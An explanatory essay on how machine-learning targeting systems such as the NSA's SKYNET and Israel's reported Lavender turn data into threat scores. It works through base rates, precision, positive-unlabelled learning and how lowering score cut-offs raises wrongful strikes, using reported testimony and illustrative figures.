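# Uncertainty about who is a threat in AI targeting systems

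## What it means for a targeting system to be uncertain

Armed forces and security services use machine-learning software to search drone video, satellite images, phone records and similar data for people, vehicles and buildings that may be threats. Militaries have used computerised aids for decades, for instance to detect objects in the sky for air defence (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). Those older programs followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input. The newer ones extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output. The best-known cases in that review are the American Project Maven and the systems that armies reportedly used in Ukraine and Gaza. All such software works from partial evidence, so some of its output is doubtful and some is wrong.

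In a hypothetical case, a drone films a man walking beside a field with a long object over his shoulder. A classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories, must label the object "rifle" or "tool". Even if it returns "rifle", four questions need separate answers before anyone has grounds to shoot: what the object is, who the man is, what his legal status is, and what he is about to do.

### Four questions about one man

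The classifier identifies only the object. Its developers trained it on many labelled pictures of rifles and tools until its labels mostly matched theirs. Even for this narrow task, it lacks some information, and its labels do not show what is missing. A 2024 essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, describes software labelling a child playing with a stick as an adult with a gun, and raises the question of how many children with sticks were in the training data. There may have been none. Sensors also leave out information, such as colour in an infrared image.

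Establishing who the man is requires different evidence, such as a face, a phone or a neighbour's report. If his name is on a list, somebody has to confirm that the man in the field is the man on the list, and a clear picture of a rifle doesn't help with that. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Wolf (2025) calls this step identification and distinguishes it from classification, the sorting of people into targets and non-targets. He observes that soldiers who meet someone face to face usually need only one of the two. Targeting with software that works from records requires both, because the software first classifies a person as a target and somebody must then find that person.

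A person's legal status depends on how the law applies to the facts, and the rifle is only one fact. A member of the enemy's armed forces is a lawful target because of that membership, whether or not he is armed, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A farmer who carries a gun to protect his livestock, an example from the Just Security essay, is a civilian, and where doubt remains, the law of war requires attackers to consider him one. In Wolf's terms, the rifle is a "proxy feature", meaning that it tends to accompany things that would make the man a target but does not make him one itself.

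The hardest question is probably what a man at the edge of a field is about to do, since the answer is a forecast. A computer can use the laws of physics to work out where a shell will land from its speed and angle, but it has nothing comparable for predicting what a person will do. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, makes the same distinction, noting that for predictions about human interactions, "we lack accurate models and directly observed data." Designers often use a simple rule instead of a forecast. One such rule in the Just Security essay marks any aircraft that approaches at more than 300 knots as a possible threat, though airliners often fly that fast and sometimes head towards military bases.

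The word "threat" obscures these differences. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024), a conference paper on displays for soldiers, describes US Army systems under development that detect, classify, recognise and identify "potential threats". A classifier trained on pictures of objects can be used to answer only one of the four questions that determine whether somebody is a threat.

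An operator who reads a 90% chance that the object is a rifle as a 90% chance that the man is a fighter can be badly wrong, even if the classifier's estimate is accurate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 90% is correct and that four in ten men with rifles in this district belong to an armed group, while the rest are farmers, guards and hunters. Suppose also that one in a hundred men without rifles belongs to the group. The chance that this man is a member is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 36%.

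### Counting the mistakes

A classifier normally gives each input a score before assigning it a label. The score may only rank the inputs, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten objects with that score are rifles. Someone chooses a cut-off, and the software flags every input that scores above it. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 people, each carrying a long object.

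| | Flagged as "rifle" | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rifle | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Carrying a tool | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole population that belongs to the sought group, here 20 people in 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of the sought group that the software fails to flag: 2 of 20, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and that is 18 of 67, about 27%. So nearly three in four flags are wrong, even though the software put 949 of the 1,000 people in the right column. (A program that never flagged anybody would get 980 right.)

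Precision depends on where the classifier is used as well as on the software. At a front line where 500 of the 1,000 people carry rifles, the same classifier flags 450 of those 500 and 25 of the others, so its precision rises to about 95%.

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that circles until it detects an armoured vehicle and then dives into it. In tests it recognises armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The first figure measures how often it misses armoured vehicles and the second how often it misidentifies school buses, but neither gives its precision, the share of its attacks that would be on armoured vehicles. If the drone came across ten armoured vehicles and a hundred school buses, it would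 attack about ten of each. Trumbull proposes flying it only at night, when children are unlikely to be aboard the buses, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools, where the buses park. The distance restriction would reduce the number of buses the drone encounters without changing its classifier.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Wolf supposes that 99% of people who show every sign of membership in an armed group are members, but that only half of the members show every sign. Requiring every sign gives very good precision but misses half the group. A lower cut-off catches more members but also more civilians. Only a cut-off that flags nobody is sure to produce no false alarms, and no armed force will accept that. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), accordingly defines minimising failures as reducing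 unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

Published error rates need careful reading because writers use different denominators. Wolf at one point defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets classified as targets, which is the false alarm rate. In the 99% example, he uses the same phrase for the share of flags that are wrong, one in a hundred, which is one minus precision. In the table above, the first definition gives 5% and the second gives 73%.

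### Who acts on the label

If a system wrongly labels an object a "rifle", the consequences depend on who, if anyone, acts next. A decision support system recommends or ranks, so its error causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) therefore describe the risk as indirect in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many instances it appears to weaken it.

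A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Under the Department of Defense directive, such a weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, alert an operator to them and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses which individual targets or specific groups to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who selects the man in the field and launches a homing missile at him is using a semi-autonomous weapon, and has had one chance to notice that the man has a hoe.

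An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. Here the label "rifle" leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it. People decided earlier what type of target the weapon could attack, in what area and for how long, but nobody made a decision about this man.

The same equipment can move from one category to another. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. The definitions are also disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating them rather than starting over. The practice they describe may soon change too. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting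 doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

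American procedure divides targeting into six steps: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and obtain approval ("target"), attack ("engage"), and assess the result. Wolf places classification and identification in "find" and "fix", so people may catch a mistake made there during the later steps, or they may come to treat it as established.

### The concern and the reply to it

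The concern is that these systems may not represent uncertainty, may represent it wrongly, or may represent it well enough while nobody downstream uses it.

A targeting system that outputs only a label doesn't show how uncertain the label is. If a man is carrying a shepherd's crook, a classifier that must choose between "rifle" and "tool" still returns one or the other. The word "rifle" looks the same on a screen whether the image was sharp or a blur at dusk, and whether the training data included thousands of similar scenes or none.

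A confidence score can itself be wrong. A score of 0.97 for "rifle" is misleading if only 60% of the objects that receive it are rifles. Such errors are more likely when the scene differs from the training data, which is also when CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail. "It turns out these AI solutions are notoriously bad at knowing when they're bad," a speaker named Rogers told AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics. Numbers also seem more authoritative than words. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), argues that decision support may further embed "the illusion of precision warfare". Even an accurate score can mislead if the reader applies it to the wrong question, as with the operator who mistook a 90% chance of a rifle for a 90% chance of a fighter.

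Even when a system reports its uncertainty, the report may have no effect. The score may be lost when a name moves from one list to the next. A reviewer may also see a low score and approve the target anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Even a diligent reviewer can take uncertainty into account only if the software records it and the reviewer sees it. An autonomous weapon has no reviewer at the moment of attack, so uncertainty affects the attack only if the designers or commanders accounted for it beforehand in the cut-off or another rule.

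Defenders of these systems reply that people also misidentify targets. Wolf recounts that NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because the attackers mistook it for another building. He sees no intrinsic reason why software must produce more false positives than people. Trumbull, in the Lieber Institute post, adds that conventional weapons also involve uncertainty, since circumstances on the ground can change while a long-range missile is in flight.

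Software might make doubt easier to see. An analyst's judgement that an object "looks like a rifle" is hard to check, but software can log a score of 0.7, and somebody can later count how many of the objects with that score were rifles. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, proposes programs that would warn operators when the vehicle they are following is no longer the one they started with, or when new cars beside a building suggest that civilians have arrived. Mobility Engineering's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* reports on research that aims to train neural networks to indicate certainty only when they are right. Target recognition is one of the intended uses.

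The Just Security essay objects to talk of machine error. It argues that when software labels a stick a gun, it has worked as its designers built it, and the fault lies with the people who acted on the label. Those people therefore need to judge how much they do not know, which is hard when they have only the label.

The reply is right that the fair comparison is with human analysts, whose mistakes are real and often unmeasured. Its more hopeful half mostly describes what software could do. Logged scores improve on an analyst's hunch only if someone later finds out what the man was carrying, and a strike may well destroy that evidence.

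## How a person is turned into a threat score

Developers can train a classifier to recognise rifles because they have thousands of labelled pictures. No armed force has comparable data on who belongs to an armed group. An intelligence agency typically starts with a short list of people it believes are members, plus the phone records of many others it knows very little about. It wants to find the remaining members among them.

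### From a list of names to a ranking

In 2023 the commander of the AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, explained at Tel Aviv University how his staff turn a person into a threat score. The Israeli army calls him only Colonel Yoav. His staff start from a list of people, whom Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him as calling "previously incriminated". The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* gives the remaining steps. The staff identify the "close circle" of the people on the list, meaning their personal connections. They compute features, rank the results and set thresholds, and they use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. Starting from personal connections narrows the search, but it also brings in people such as brothers, doctors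 and landlords.

A feature is a number computed from the records, such as how many cell towers a phone connected to in a week or what share of its calls were incoming. During training, the software adjusts its internal settings until people on the list of known members get high scores and other people get low ones. It then scores the people who are not on the list, and those who most resemble the known members get the highest scores.

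Few of these features are directly connected with fighting. SKYNET was an American programme that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Its analysts looked for "excessive SIM or handset swapping", phones that only received calls, overnight trips and visits to airports (The Intercept, 2015). These are proxy features in Wolf's sense. A courier who fears surveillance may well swap SIM cards, but so do people looking for cheap tariffs, and a man who only receives calls may be out of credit. Israel's Lavender system reportedly learned from photos and social media connections as well as phone data (Fortune, 2024), although the IDF (2024) states that a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot by itself make him a target.

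Colonel Yoav said that the new methods helped produce 200 new targets during ten days of war in May 2021, work that had at times taken almost a year. Reports of his talk differ on what the software did. Israel Defense says it uses a list of dangerous people to find others, while Ynetnews says it picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". The second task is much safer for civilians, because a mistake would usually mean confusing a commander with one of his men. None of the three reports gives an error rate for either task.

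### What the score measures

Machine-learning researchers use the term positive-unlabelled learning for training on a list of known members (the "positives") and a mass of people whose status is unknown (the "unlabelled"). The usual technique, according to *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017), is to treat the unlabelled cases as negatives. For an intelligence agency, that means training the software on the assumption that everyone not yet on the list is innocent.

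Software trained this way estimates the probability that a person is on the list, which is much lower than the probability that he is a member. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how the two are related. They were working on proteins, but the argument carries over. Suppose the list contains no mistakes, so that a person is on it only if he is a member and the agency has found him out. Then for somebody with phone records x:

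P(on the list | x) = P(member | x) × P(on the list | member, x)

Now suppose that the agency is equally likely to have found any member, whatever his phone records look like. The last term is then a constant, c, which is the share of all members already on the list:

P(on the list | x) = c × P(member | x)

If the agency knows one member in ten, c is 0.1, and a man whose records make him 60% likely to be a member gets a score of 0.06. If it knows three in ten, the same score of 0.06 means a 20% chance. An officer who doesn't know c cannot tell from the score whether the chance is 60% or 20%. He can still use the scores to rank people, because dividing every score by the same c doesn't change their order.

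The agency can't calculate c, the share of members on its list, because it doesn't know how many members there are. Elkan and Noto propose estimating c by averaging the scores of known members whom the developers kept out of the training data. On artificial data, this gave 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. Estimating c would be harder for people, because the derivation assumes that everyone with phone records like a known member's is also a member. If only half the people with such records are members, the estimate of c is half its true value, and every probability of membership calculated from it is twice what it should be. The method also needs the list and the unlabelled cases to come from a single random sample. Elkan and Noto note that when developers collect the two separately, they cannot work out from the data what share of the population belongs to the group.

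Even the ranking depends on the assumption that known members are a random sample of all members, which is hard to believe of an armed group. Agencies first find the members who are careless or live near an informer. Suppose 30% of people with one calling pattern are members, and the agency has found 10% of those members. People with that pattern score 0.03. Suppose 60% of people with a second, more cautious pattern are members, but the agency has found only 2% of those members. People with the second pattern score 0.012, so the software ranks them lower although they are twice as likely to be members. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* calls this setting "particularly challenging". Feedback from officers may make the bias worse, because they mostly examine people the software has already ranked highly, and the members they confirm will resemble those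 already known.

### Seven phones

The fullest public record of such a system is *SKYNET* (2015), a set of June 2012 slides from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States government. Edward Snowden leaked the slides and The Intercept published them. NSA analysts were looking for people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had seven phones that they attributed to couriers, and records of about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. They looked for strangers who used their phones in similar ways and, unlike Colonel Yoav's staff, did not follow contacts outward from the known phones. They described each phone by 80 features of calling and travel. The couriers' phones, for instance, connected to more different cell towers than a typical Pakistani phone.

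To test a detector, the analysts set aside one of the seven courier phones and trained the detector on the other six. They then compared the seventh phone's score with the scores of random Pakistani phones, whose owners they assumed to be innocent. They repeated this for each of the seven.

Their first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored each phone by its closeness to that average. In early trials, it could be set so that its miss rate and false alarm rate were both between 10% and 20%. It did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region, presumably because the owners of those phones travelled the same roads as the couriers.

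A random forest did far better. It combines many decision trees, each of which classifies a phone through a series of yes-or-no tests on its data, and the score reflects how many trees classify the phone as a courier's. The analysts trained it with 100,000 random phones as the innocent group. They reported its false alarm rate at the cut-off where it missed half the couriers, and wrote on one slide that the low rates were available "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

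They then enlarged the list by searching the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", taking the mobile numbers they found, and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data cut the false alarm rate from 0.18% to 0.008%.

| Detector | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Phones already under surveillance among the 500 top scorers |
|---|---|---|
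| Guessing | 50% | 0.64 (expected) |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 |

There are reasons to doubt the last row. A phone number in a report about couriers may not belong to a courier. By keeping only the "interesting" travellers, the analysts also selected for the behaviour that the features measure, which directly violates the random-sample assumption. The tests were also very small. A false alarm rate of 0.008% corresponds to eight phones in 100,000, and the miss rate is based on only seven phones. The detector found four of those seven, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 90% for the share of couriers it would find in general. On another of the analysts' measures, the average reciprocal rank of the held-out couriers, the enlarged list did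 slightly worse than the original (1/14 against 1/9.9).

Treating random phones as innocent probably did little damage here, because couriers are so rare that 100,000 random phones might well include none. It matters a great deal for a larger group. If one person in fifty is a member, 100,000 random people include about 2,000 members. Training then lowers the scores the software gives to people like them, and any of those members that the software correctly flags count as false alarms in the test. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (Claesen et al., 2015) shows that measuring a classifier's errors in this situation essentially amounts to estimating how many members are hidden among the unlabelled people. Its method also assumes that the known members are a random sample of all members.

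### What 0.008% means among 55 million phones

A false alarm rate of 0.008% sounds negligible, but an analyst with a flagged phone in front of him needs the precision. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. Correct flags make up b(1 − m) of the population and false ones (1 − b)f, so:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Among 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18% produces about 99,000 false alarms, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also reports. The lower rate, 0.008%, produces about 4,400. Nobody outside al-Qaeda knew how many couriers there were, so any base rate is a guess. If there were 200, software with a 50% miss rate would find 100 of them. Its precision, the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers, would be about 0.1% at the higher false alarm rate and about 2% (100 in 4,500) at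 the lower one.

Precision stays low even if the assumptions change. Testing on seven phones leaves a wide range of possible miss rates, but across that range, precision at the lower false alarm rate would still be only about 1% to 4%. If there were 2,000 couriers instead of 200, it would be 19%. For half the flags to be right with 200 couriers, the software could make only 100 false alarms, or one for every 550,000 phones. A test on 100,000 random phones is too small to establish a rate that low.

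An intelligence agency would want such a tool because a flag raises the chance that a phone belongs to a courier from one in 275,000 to about one in 45. That is an enormous help in deciding whose records an analyst should read next, but it would be a terrible reason to kill anyone, because about 44 of every 45 flagged phones would not belong to a courier.

The NSA could also have set a much stricter cut-off than the one in this calculation, and its analysts did examine the 500 highest scorers. They were encouraged that the agency was already watching 21 of them, about 33 times as many as would be expected by chance. But a phone under surveillance does not necessarily belong to a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones might have belonged to undiscovered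 couriers or to innocent people such as lorry drivers. The analysts had no confirmed identifications to check the results against, so they could not calculate the precision even for this short list.

### The critics and the journalist

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the work "bad science" in remarks quoted by Popular Science. He objected that there were very few known terrorists with whom to train and test a model, and that the results would be worthless if the analysts had used the same records for both. The analysts avoided this problem with the courier phones by holding each one out of training in turn. The slides are less clear about the 100,000 random phones. If the forest had been trained on those phones as innocent, it would score them low in the test, and the false alarm rate would look better than it was. Ball's milder comments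 to SC Magazine seem right. He described random forests as a good method but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

One slide lists the highest scorer among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as "PROB" Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. "PROB" is apparently short for "probably". The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and adds that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages for broadcast. CPJ (2015), a press freedom organisation, pointed out in his defence that journalists in Pakistan routinely interview militants.

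Zaidan already had a number on a terrorist watch list, which suggests that the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. The accusation therefore probably did not start with the software. The slides contain no evidence for the label. The danger is that a high score looks like independent confirmation of an existing suspicion, when both may come from the same contacts and journeys.

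The classifier worked in a narrow sense. The analysts were looking for people who travelled and used their phones like al-Qaeda's couriers, and a reporter who travelled to meet al-Qaeda's leaders fits that description. He might also have been worth watching. Bin Laden warned in 2010 that journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", might be under surveillance without knowing it. But phone records contain very little that would distinguish a man who carries messages for a group from one who reports on it, and changing the cut-off score cannot add that information.

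The text of the slides supports SKYNET's defenders, who say it describes an experiment. Some coverage had suggested that SKYNET picked targets for drones. The last slide calls the results preliminary and describes the number of watched phones near the top only as "hopefully indicative" of good performance in real use. The NSA's second *SKYNET* deck lists courier models alongside other components, such as simpler rules about travel and handset use, and includes a stage of "analytic triage". It is also doubtful that a courier score led straight to a strike, because a courier is more useful alive to an agency that wants to find his employer, and the CIA found bin Laden by tracking a courier.

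The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used information about the people SKYNET identified. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. His remark shows that phone records contributed to strikes, but there is no public proof that a SKYNET score ever did.

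## Where the cut-off is set: the case of Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported allegations by Israeli intelligence officers that scores from Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, led directly to strikes. The officers said that the army chose the score above which a man became a target, lowered it when targets ran short, and knew roughly how many people Lavender had marked by mistake. The Israeli military denies most of this.

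### What the officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on the accounts of six anonymous officers who had worked first-hand with AI targeting during the war. They said that before October 2023, the army marked only senior commanders for killing at home, after an officer had checked the evidence against each one. After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October, the army decided to mark every member of Hamas's military wing for killing at home, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members and didn't know who they were.

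Lavender supplied the names of suspected militants. The officers said it had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At first, officers used it only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, Abraham reports, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged 90% of the results correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

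One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, listening to check that the person on the phone was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had made a mistake. At that pace, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could not reveal that a man was a civilian, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

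The voice check did provide evidence of how many men the software wrongly marked. If its mistakes fell equally on men and women, each woman the reviewers rejected would suggest roughly one wrongly marked man whom they let through. The true number was probably higher, because the officers said the software confused militants with police and civil defence workers, mistakes that probably fell more often on men. Abraham's sources don't mention anyone making this count.

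The cut-off changed over time. "In a day without targets", B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and he recalled superiors shouting for more targets. The figure of 37,000 people was a peak, and it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative at the time. When the definition was broad, the software flagged civil defence workers and police officers.

The pressure may have come from the top. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. Those targets were not necessarily people, but the exchange shows how a shortage of names could put pressure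 on whoever set the cut-off.

### What the military disputes

The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The main disagreements are these:

| | Officers' account | Military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores residents for likely membership | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Who identifies a junior target | The software, followed by a voice check | An analyst, after an independent examination |
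| Civilians whom a strike on a junior operative may kill | A fixed limit, at times 15 or 20 | A separate assessment for each strike |

The two accounts differ partly because the military cites its directives, while the officers describe what they say happened in the first weeks of the war. They could both be accurate if officers ignored the directives or superiors waived them. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. UPI (2024) reported that Israel defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

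The denial that any system makes predictions about people is harder to accept, because Colonel Yoav's 2023 lecture described software that did something very similar. His slides, which Abraham obtained, show a program that rates Palestinians by their similarity to known militants, though he also stressed that people make the decisions. Calling Lavender a database doesn't rule out such ratings. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet, but a spreadsheet can hold a column of scores and sort people by it.

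The lecture is good evidence that the army had a ranking system with an adjustable cut-off by 2021, but it does not prove that officers approved strikes in 20 seconds in late 2023. The public evidence for that claim, the 37,000 names and the 90% sample is testimony. The Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm the testimony because +972 shared the same accounts with it, as Fortune reported. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that nobody can fully gauge the claims without access to the military's systems.

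More testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that features 24 anonymous interviewees. Its title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the interviewees speak about different subjects and that the film draws on Abraham's earlier reporting. The film may therefore be weaker corroboration than the number of interviewees suggests. The article also criticises the filmmakers for not asking the military to respond before release.

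Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* summarises the military's ten-page reply. In it, the military says that AI "has never independently selected targets", describes Lavender as a database that assists analysts, and denies that its directives ever gave automatic authorisation for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. It also says that most interviewees saw only the early intelligence stages, while other staff planned and approved the strikes. This last point is fair on collateral damage, which B. himself said was examined later, but weaker on identity, because a planner who receives a name has little reason to ask again whether the man is a militant.

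*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, presents the scores and the adjustable cut-off as fact and names positive-unlabelled learning as the method. Rehak cites journalistic projects for what is known about the data, so the interview does not independently confirm the officers' claims.

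### What "10% wrong" describes

If the officers reported the sample correctly, the 10% is one minus precision, meaning that one in ten people on the list should not have been there. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) rightly cautions that the figure comes from sources describing an internal assessment and that nobody has independently audited it.

An error rate of 10% among the people marked is impressive for machine learning. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people, or about 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. SKYNET's first random forest had a similar false alarm rate but far lower precision, mainly because al-Qaeda couriers were much rarer in Pakistan than members of armed groups are in Gaza. The sample couldn't show what share of armed group members Lavender missed, because the staff checked only people it had marked.

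An average over a list is also a poor guide to any one person on it. With invented figures, the 37,000 might divide like this:

| | People | Share wrong | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 20,000 | 3% | 600 |
| Lower scorers | 17,000 | 18% | 3,060 |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 9.9% | 3,660 |

An officer who has heard that the system is 90% accurate will apply that figure to everyone. But the chance of a mistake is nearly one in five for a man in the second row, which is six times the chance for a man in the first row.

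A proposal to lower the cut-off should be judged by its marginal error, which is the share of mistakes among the people it would add. If the army added another 5,000 people and 35% of them were wrongly marked, the average error over the whole list would rise only from 9.9% to 12.9%, which looks tolerable. A commander who watches only the average can therefore keep lowering the cut-off for a long time before the error rate alarms him.

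Sorting the mistakes in the original check by score would have made this difference obvious, with no need to check more people. A random sample of 300 from the invented list would include about 162 high scorers, with five mistakes among them, and 138 lower scorers, with 25. Abraham's sources don't say whether anyone sorted the mistakes this way.

They do say that the cut-off changed, so the error rate may have changed after it was measured. If the list held 20,000 names when the staff drew their sample and 10% were wrong, and the army later added 17,000 names of which 25% were wrong, the error rate over the full list would be about 17%, but nobody would have measured it. Multiplying 37,000 by 10% therefore assumes that the error rate found two weeks into the war still held when the list was at its longest.

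The war also changed how people behaved. A book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200 suggests raising a person's score for frequent changes of phone or address. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used these features. One of its users told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and people fleeing bombardment also change address. A feature that set militants apart in peacetime would then fit a large part of the population, which is an example of distribution shift.

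### How far to trust the sample

Chance alone leaves some doubt. "Several hundred" is vague, but if the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) ≈ 0.017

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 7% to 13%. Across 37,000 people, that is about 2,400 to 5,000 wrongly marked. A larger sample would narrow the interval, and the army could surely have taken one for a decision about this many lives.

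A larger sample would not correct the checkers' own mistakes. They presumably worked from intelligence much like the data that had produced the scores, so a phone registered to the wrong man could both raise his score and lead the checkers to confirm it. If the checkers caught only two in three of the people wrongly marked, and never rejected a real member, an observed error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 15%.

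The bigger problem is what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham reports that the sample showed 90% accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later in the same article he describes the remaining 10% as people who were not members of Hamas's military wing at all. These standards differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a civil defence worker might count as affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have marked the software's mistakes as correct.

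Suppose that of 1,000 people on the list, 900 have some affiliation with Hamas, and 100 of those 900 do only civilian work. The error rate is 10% if only people with no affiliation count as errors, and 20% if those who do only civilian work count too. In its statement, the military gives two grounds on which a person is a lawful target, membership of an organised armed group and direct participation in hostilities. A job in a ministry meets neither.

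The share of civilians among the dead could be much higher than 10%. The officers said the army usually struck these men at home with their families. If 100 strikes each killed the marked man and four relatives who belonged to no armed group, 500 people would die. With 10% of the marked men misidentified, 90 of the dead, or 18%, would be members. With a perfect list, the share would be 20%.

### Deriving a cut-off from costs

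Decision theory offers a way to choose a cut-off deliberately. Let p be the probability that a man is a real threat. Count the harm of leaving one real threat alone as 1, and the harm of striking a man who is no threat as W. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and holding back has an expected cost of p. Striking is the less costly choice only if (1 − p)W < p, which rearranges to

p > W / (W + 1)

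If a wrong strike counts 20 times as much as a missed threat, the cut-off is 20/21, or about 95%. If 100 men each have a 90% chance of being a threat, striking them all means about ten wrong strikes, which count as much as 200 missed threats. Sparing them all means missing about 90 threats, so a 90% chance isn't enough.

The formula also works backwards. An army that strikes everyone above a probability c behaves as if W were c / (1 − c):

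| Cut-off | Implied cost of a wrong strike, in missed threats |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

Lowering the cut-off from 95% to 80% therefore cuts the implied weight of a wrongly killed man from 19 missed threats to 4. There can be a good reason to do this. If ground troops are about to enter a district, for example, a militant left alone there may do more harm than he would have done a week earlier. But B.'s reason was that the high scorers had run out, which has no bearing on how dangerous the next man is or what his life is worth. An army that sets its cut-off by weighing wrongful deaths against missed threats stops striking when no one is left above it, whereas an army with a quota lowers the cut-off and carries on, so the implied value of a civilian's life falls on days when targets are scarce.

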